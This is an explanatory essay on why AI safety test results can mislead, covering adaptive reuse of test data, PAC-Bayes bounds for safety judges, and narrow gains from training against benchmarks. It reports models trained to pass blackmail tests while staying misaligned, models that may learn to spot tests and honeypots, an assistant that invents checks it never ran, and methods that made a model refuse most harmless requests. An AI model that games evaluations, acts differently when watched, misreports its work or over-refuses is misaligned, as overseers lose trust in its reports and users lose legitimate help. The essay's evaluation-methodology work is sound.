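A badly designed pass mark can reward small tests by making them easier to pass, even though they give weaker guarantees. Chen and colleagues rejected a method as harmful to a model's general abilities only if the confidence interval for the resulting model's score fell entirely below the original model's. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a model could lose about 11 points and still pass. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The researchers acknowledge that their check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that abilities are unchanged.

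### When earlier scores shape the next candidate

Dividing the risk by 1,000 works if the candidates don't depend on the test results. But researchers usually look at those results before designing the next candidate.

Suppose the assistant invents a check in 1% of sessions and the test uses 3,000 fixed tasks. The first run produces about 30 failures. The researchers read them and retrain the assistant until it handles those tasks correctly. The second run has no failures, which seems to support a bound of 0.1%. If the retraining changed nothing else, the true rate is still about 1%. Correcting for having tested two versions of the assistant would raise the bound only to 0.12%.

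*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) used random data to show that much less feedback can also mislead. Each record had 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin toss, so no classifier could be expected to be right more than half the time on new data. There were 10,000 records in the training set and another 10,000 in the holdout set, which is supposed to provide an independent test. A simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label was large enough and had the same sign in both sets. A classifier built from 500 of these attributes scored over 63% on the holdout set. The analyst had used the holdout set only to check attributes one at a time, but each check favored attributes that happened to match it, and these small coincidences added up.

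The simplest fix is to draw fresh inputs for each new candidate, which is easy when P is a program. Even with fresh inputs, about 50 of the 1,000 candidates would pass, so the number of candidates still matters.

When fresh inputs are hard to obtain, the tester can limit the feedback instead. Dwork and colleagues argue that researchers who learn little from the test could have reached only a limited number of candidates, so a correction can cover them all. Suppose the tester reports only "pass" or "fail", and the researchers stop at the first pass. Every earlier result is "fail", so the results can't guide them towards one candidate rather than another. The bound of 3.3 × 10⁻³ for 1,000 candidates therefore still holds. If they continue after a pass, their next candidate can depend on which one passed, and the number of possible candidates grows.

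The table applies this argument to a test that reuses the same 3,000 inputs. The last column gives the 95% bound for a candidate with no failures.

| What the researchers learn | Candidates tested | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| One result, at the end | 1 | 0.10% |
| Pass or fail, stopping at the first pass | up to 1,000 | 0.33% |
| Pass or fail, stopping at the third pass | up to 1,000 | 0.73% |
| The number of failures each time | 20 | 5.0% |
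| Pass or fail, with no limit on passes | 1,000 | 21% |

These are worst-case figures, and researchers who don't exploit the feedback may overfit far less. But a test can become unreliable within a few dozen rounds if its leaderboard shows exact scores, whereas it can stay usable for thousands if the leaderboard reports only a first pass.

Dwork and colleagues also propose Thresholdout, which reveals a holdout score, with random noise added, only when it differs noticeably from the training score. Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result in their experiment. It is less suitable for rare failures, because its precision improves only with the square root of the sample size. Distinguishing a failure rate of 0.1% from zero would take millions of inputs.

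### Bounds that hold for a whole class

Another approach is to cover every candidate that the researchers could have chosen, tested or not. They fix a code for describing candidates before seeing the data, and give a candidate whose description takes b bits a share of about 2^(−b) of the total risk. If the chosen candidate makes no errors on n examples, its bound is approximately

(b × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

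The researchers can then choose a candidate after seeing all the results, because the bound already covers every candidate. Each doubling of the number of candidates adds one bit to the penalty in the bound, so choosing one of 1,000 adds about 10 bits.

PAC-Bayes bounds extend this idea and allow for errors. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) use them in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* to certify judges that label responses as safe or unsafe. They start with an existing judge, such as Llama Guard, train a small adjustment to its weights, and then compress that adjustment, in one case to only 80 bits. They use the same labeled examples for training and for the certificate, so they don't need a separate test set.

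On a collection of about 300,000 labeled responses, the paper's most compact adjustments had certified error rates of at most 17% to 23%, depending on the judge. Adjustments made with a standard method took 0.8 million to 28 million bits, and their bound was 100%, which guarantees nothing. The smallest collection had 792 examples, so by the paper's formula, even an 80-bit adjustment that made no errors on them would get a bound of about 8%.

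These certificates bound the judge's overall error rate. That rate can be low even if the judge misses every rare failure, so a tester would still need a separate bound on the judge's sensitivity.

The certificates also apply only while the model being judged, its sampling settings, its standing instructions and the distribution of prompts all stay the same. Lamb and colleagues treat changes in these as out of scope. Using a certified judge to train the coding assistant changes the model being judged, so the certificate no longer applies.

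### Training a model until it passes

Corrections and fresh inputs protect against a misleading sample, but they don't help if the researchers optimize the model for P itself. Suppose they train the assistant on tasks from the test script until it invents a check in only one session in 10,000. Fresh sessions from the script would correctly confirm this rate. But the assistant may have learned to report accurately only on projects like those in the script, and may still invent checks in 1% of other sessions. It could even get worse elsewhere, for example if it learned to recognize the script's tasks and took more shortcuts on all others.

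Chen and colleagues observed this kind of narrow improvement. They had a team of agents work on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, but scored the team on only one benchmark. On that benchmark, the best method closed 70.9% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap, where the negative figure means that the model got worse. The agents never saw the test questions, so memorizing them can't explain the result.

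A larger experiment on jailbreaks had a similar outcome. Three teams each worked on a different benchmark, and the typical agent's best method closed 69%, 24% or 79% of the gap on its own benchmark, depending on the team. On benchmarks the teams had not worked on, the winning methods made almost no difference on average. Some rejected methods had raised their scores by making the model refuse more, and one model complied with only 6% of harmless requests as a result.

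Anthropic found the same problem with its own models. *Teaching Claude why* reports that training on prompts very similar to a blackmail test greatly reduced blackmail but did not improve results on a separate alignment assessment. Anthropic considers such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. Other training did generalize, including training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about AIs behaving admirably.

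Developers can also optimize for a test by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that training on examples resembling honeypots (staged opportunities to misbehave) might make a model better at noticing tests. According to *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5*, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 but not Claude Opus 4.5 on such examples, yet both mentioned being tested about equally often. Anthropic had changed other parts of the training too, so comparing these two older models can't isolate the effect of the examples.

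### Keeping a second distribution secret

Testing on inputs from a different, undisclosed distribution may show that an improvement is narrow, and a small sample can be enough. If the assistant still invents checks in 1% of sessions outside the script, a sample of 300 sessions from outside the script has a 95% chance of including at least one invented check.

Chen and colleagues built this into their main experiment. The agents had to improve three to five benchmarks at once, and they scored zero overall if any of these failed to improve. Another benchmark, kept in files the agents couldn't read, tested the same kind of misbehavior in a new setting. For prompt injection, for example, the hidden benchmark required the model to use tools. The top-scoring method beat the original model on the hidden benchmark for all ten kinds of misbehavior, so optimizing for several distributions worked much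 better than optimizing for one.

A hidden test loses its independence once researchers use it to make choices. Chen and colleagues used theirs to choose among the leading methods, so they also ran a check with Petri, an automated auditor that generates its own conversations. They had not used Petri's results to select anything in this experiment.

Petri's audits also gave some evidence that methods at the top of the ranking were little safer than those in the middle. For deception, its danger rating (from 1 to 10) was 8.1 for a method near the bottom, 5.4 for one in the middle and 5.7 for the winner. For prompt injection, the corresponding ratings were 7.8, 2.5 and 2.1. The researchers audited only four methods for each problem, too few to tell whether the benefit of a higher score really levels off.

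Passing a hidden test doesn't extend the original guarantee to new situations. After 300 clean sessions, the test can only bound the rate of misbehavior on the hidden distribution at 1%, and a trigger missing from both distributions would go undetected.
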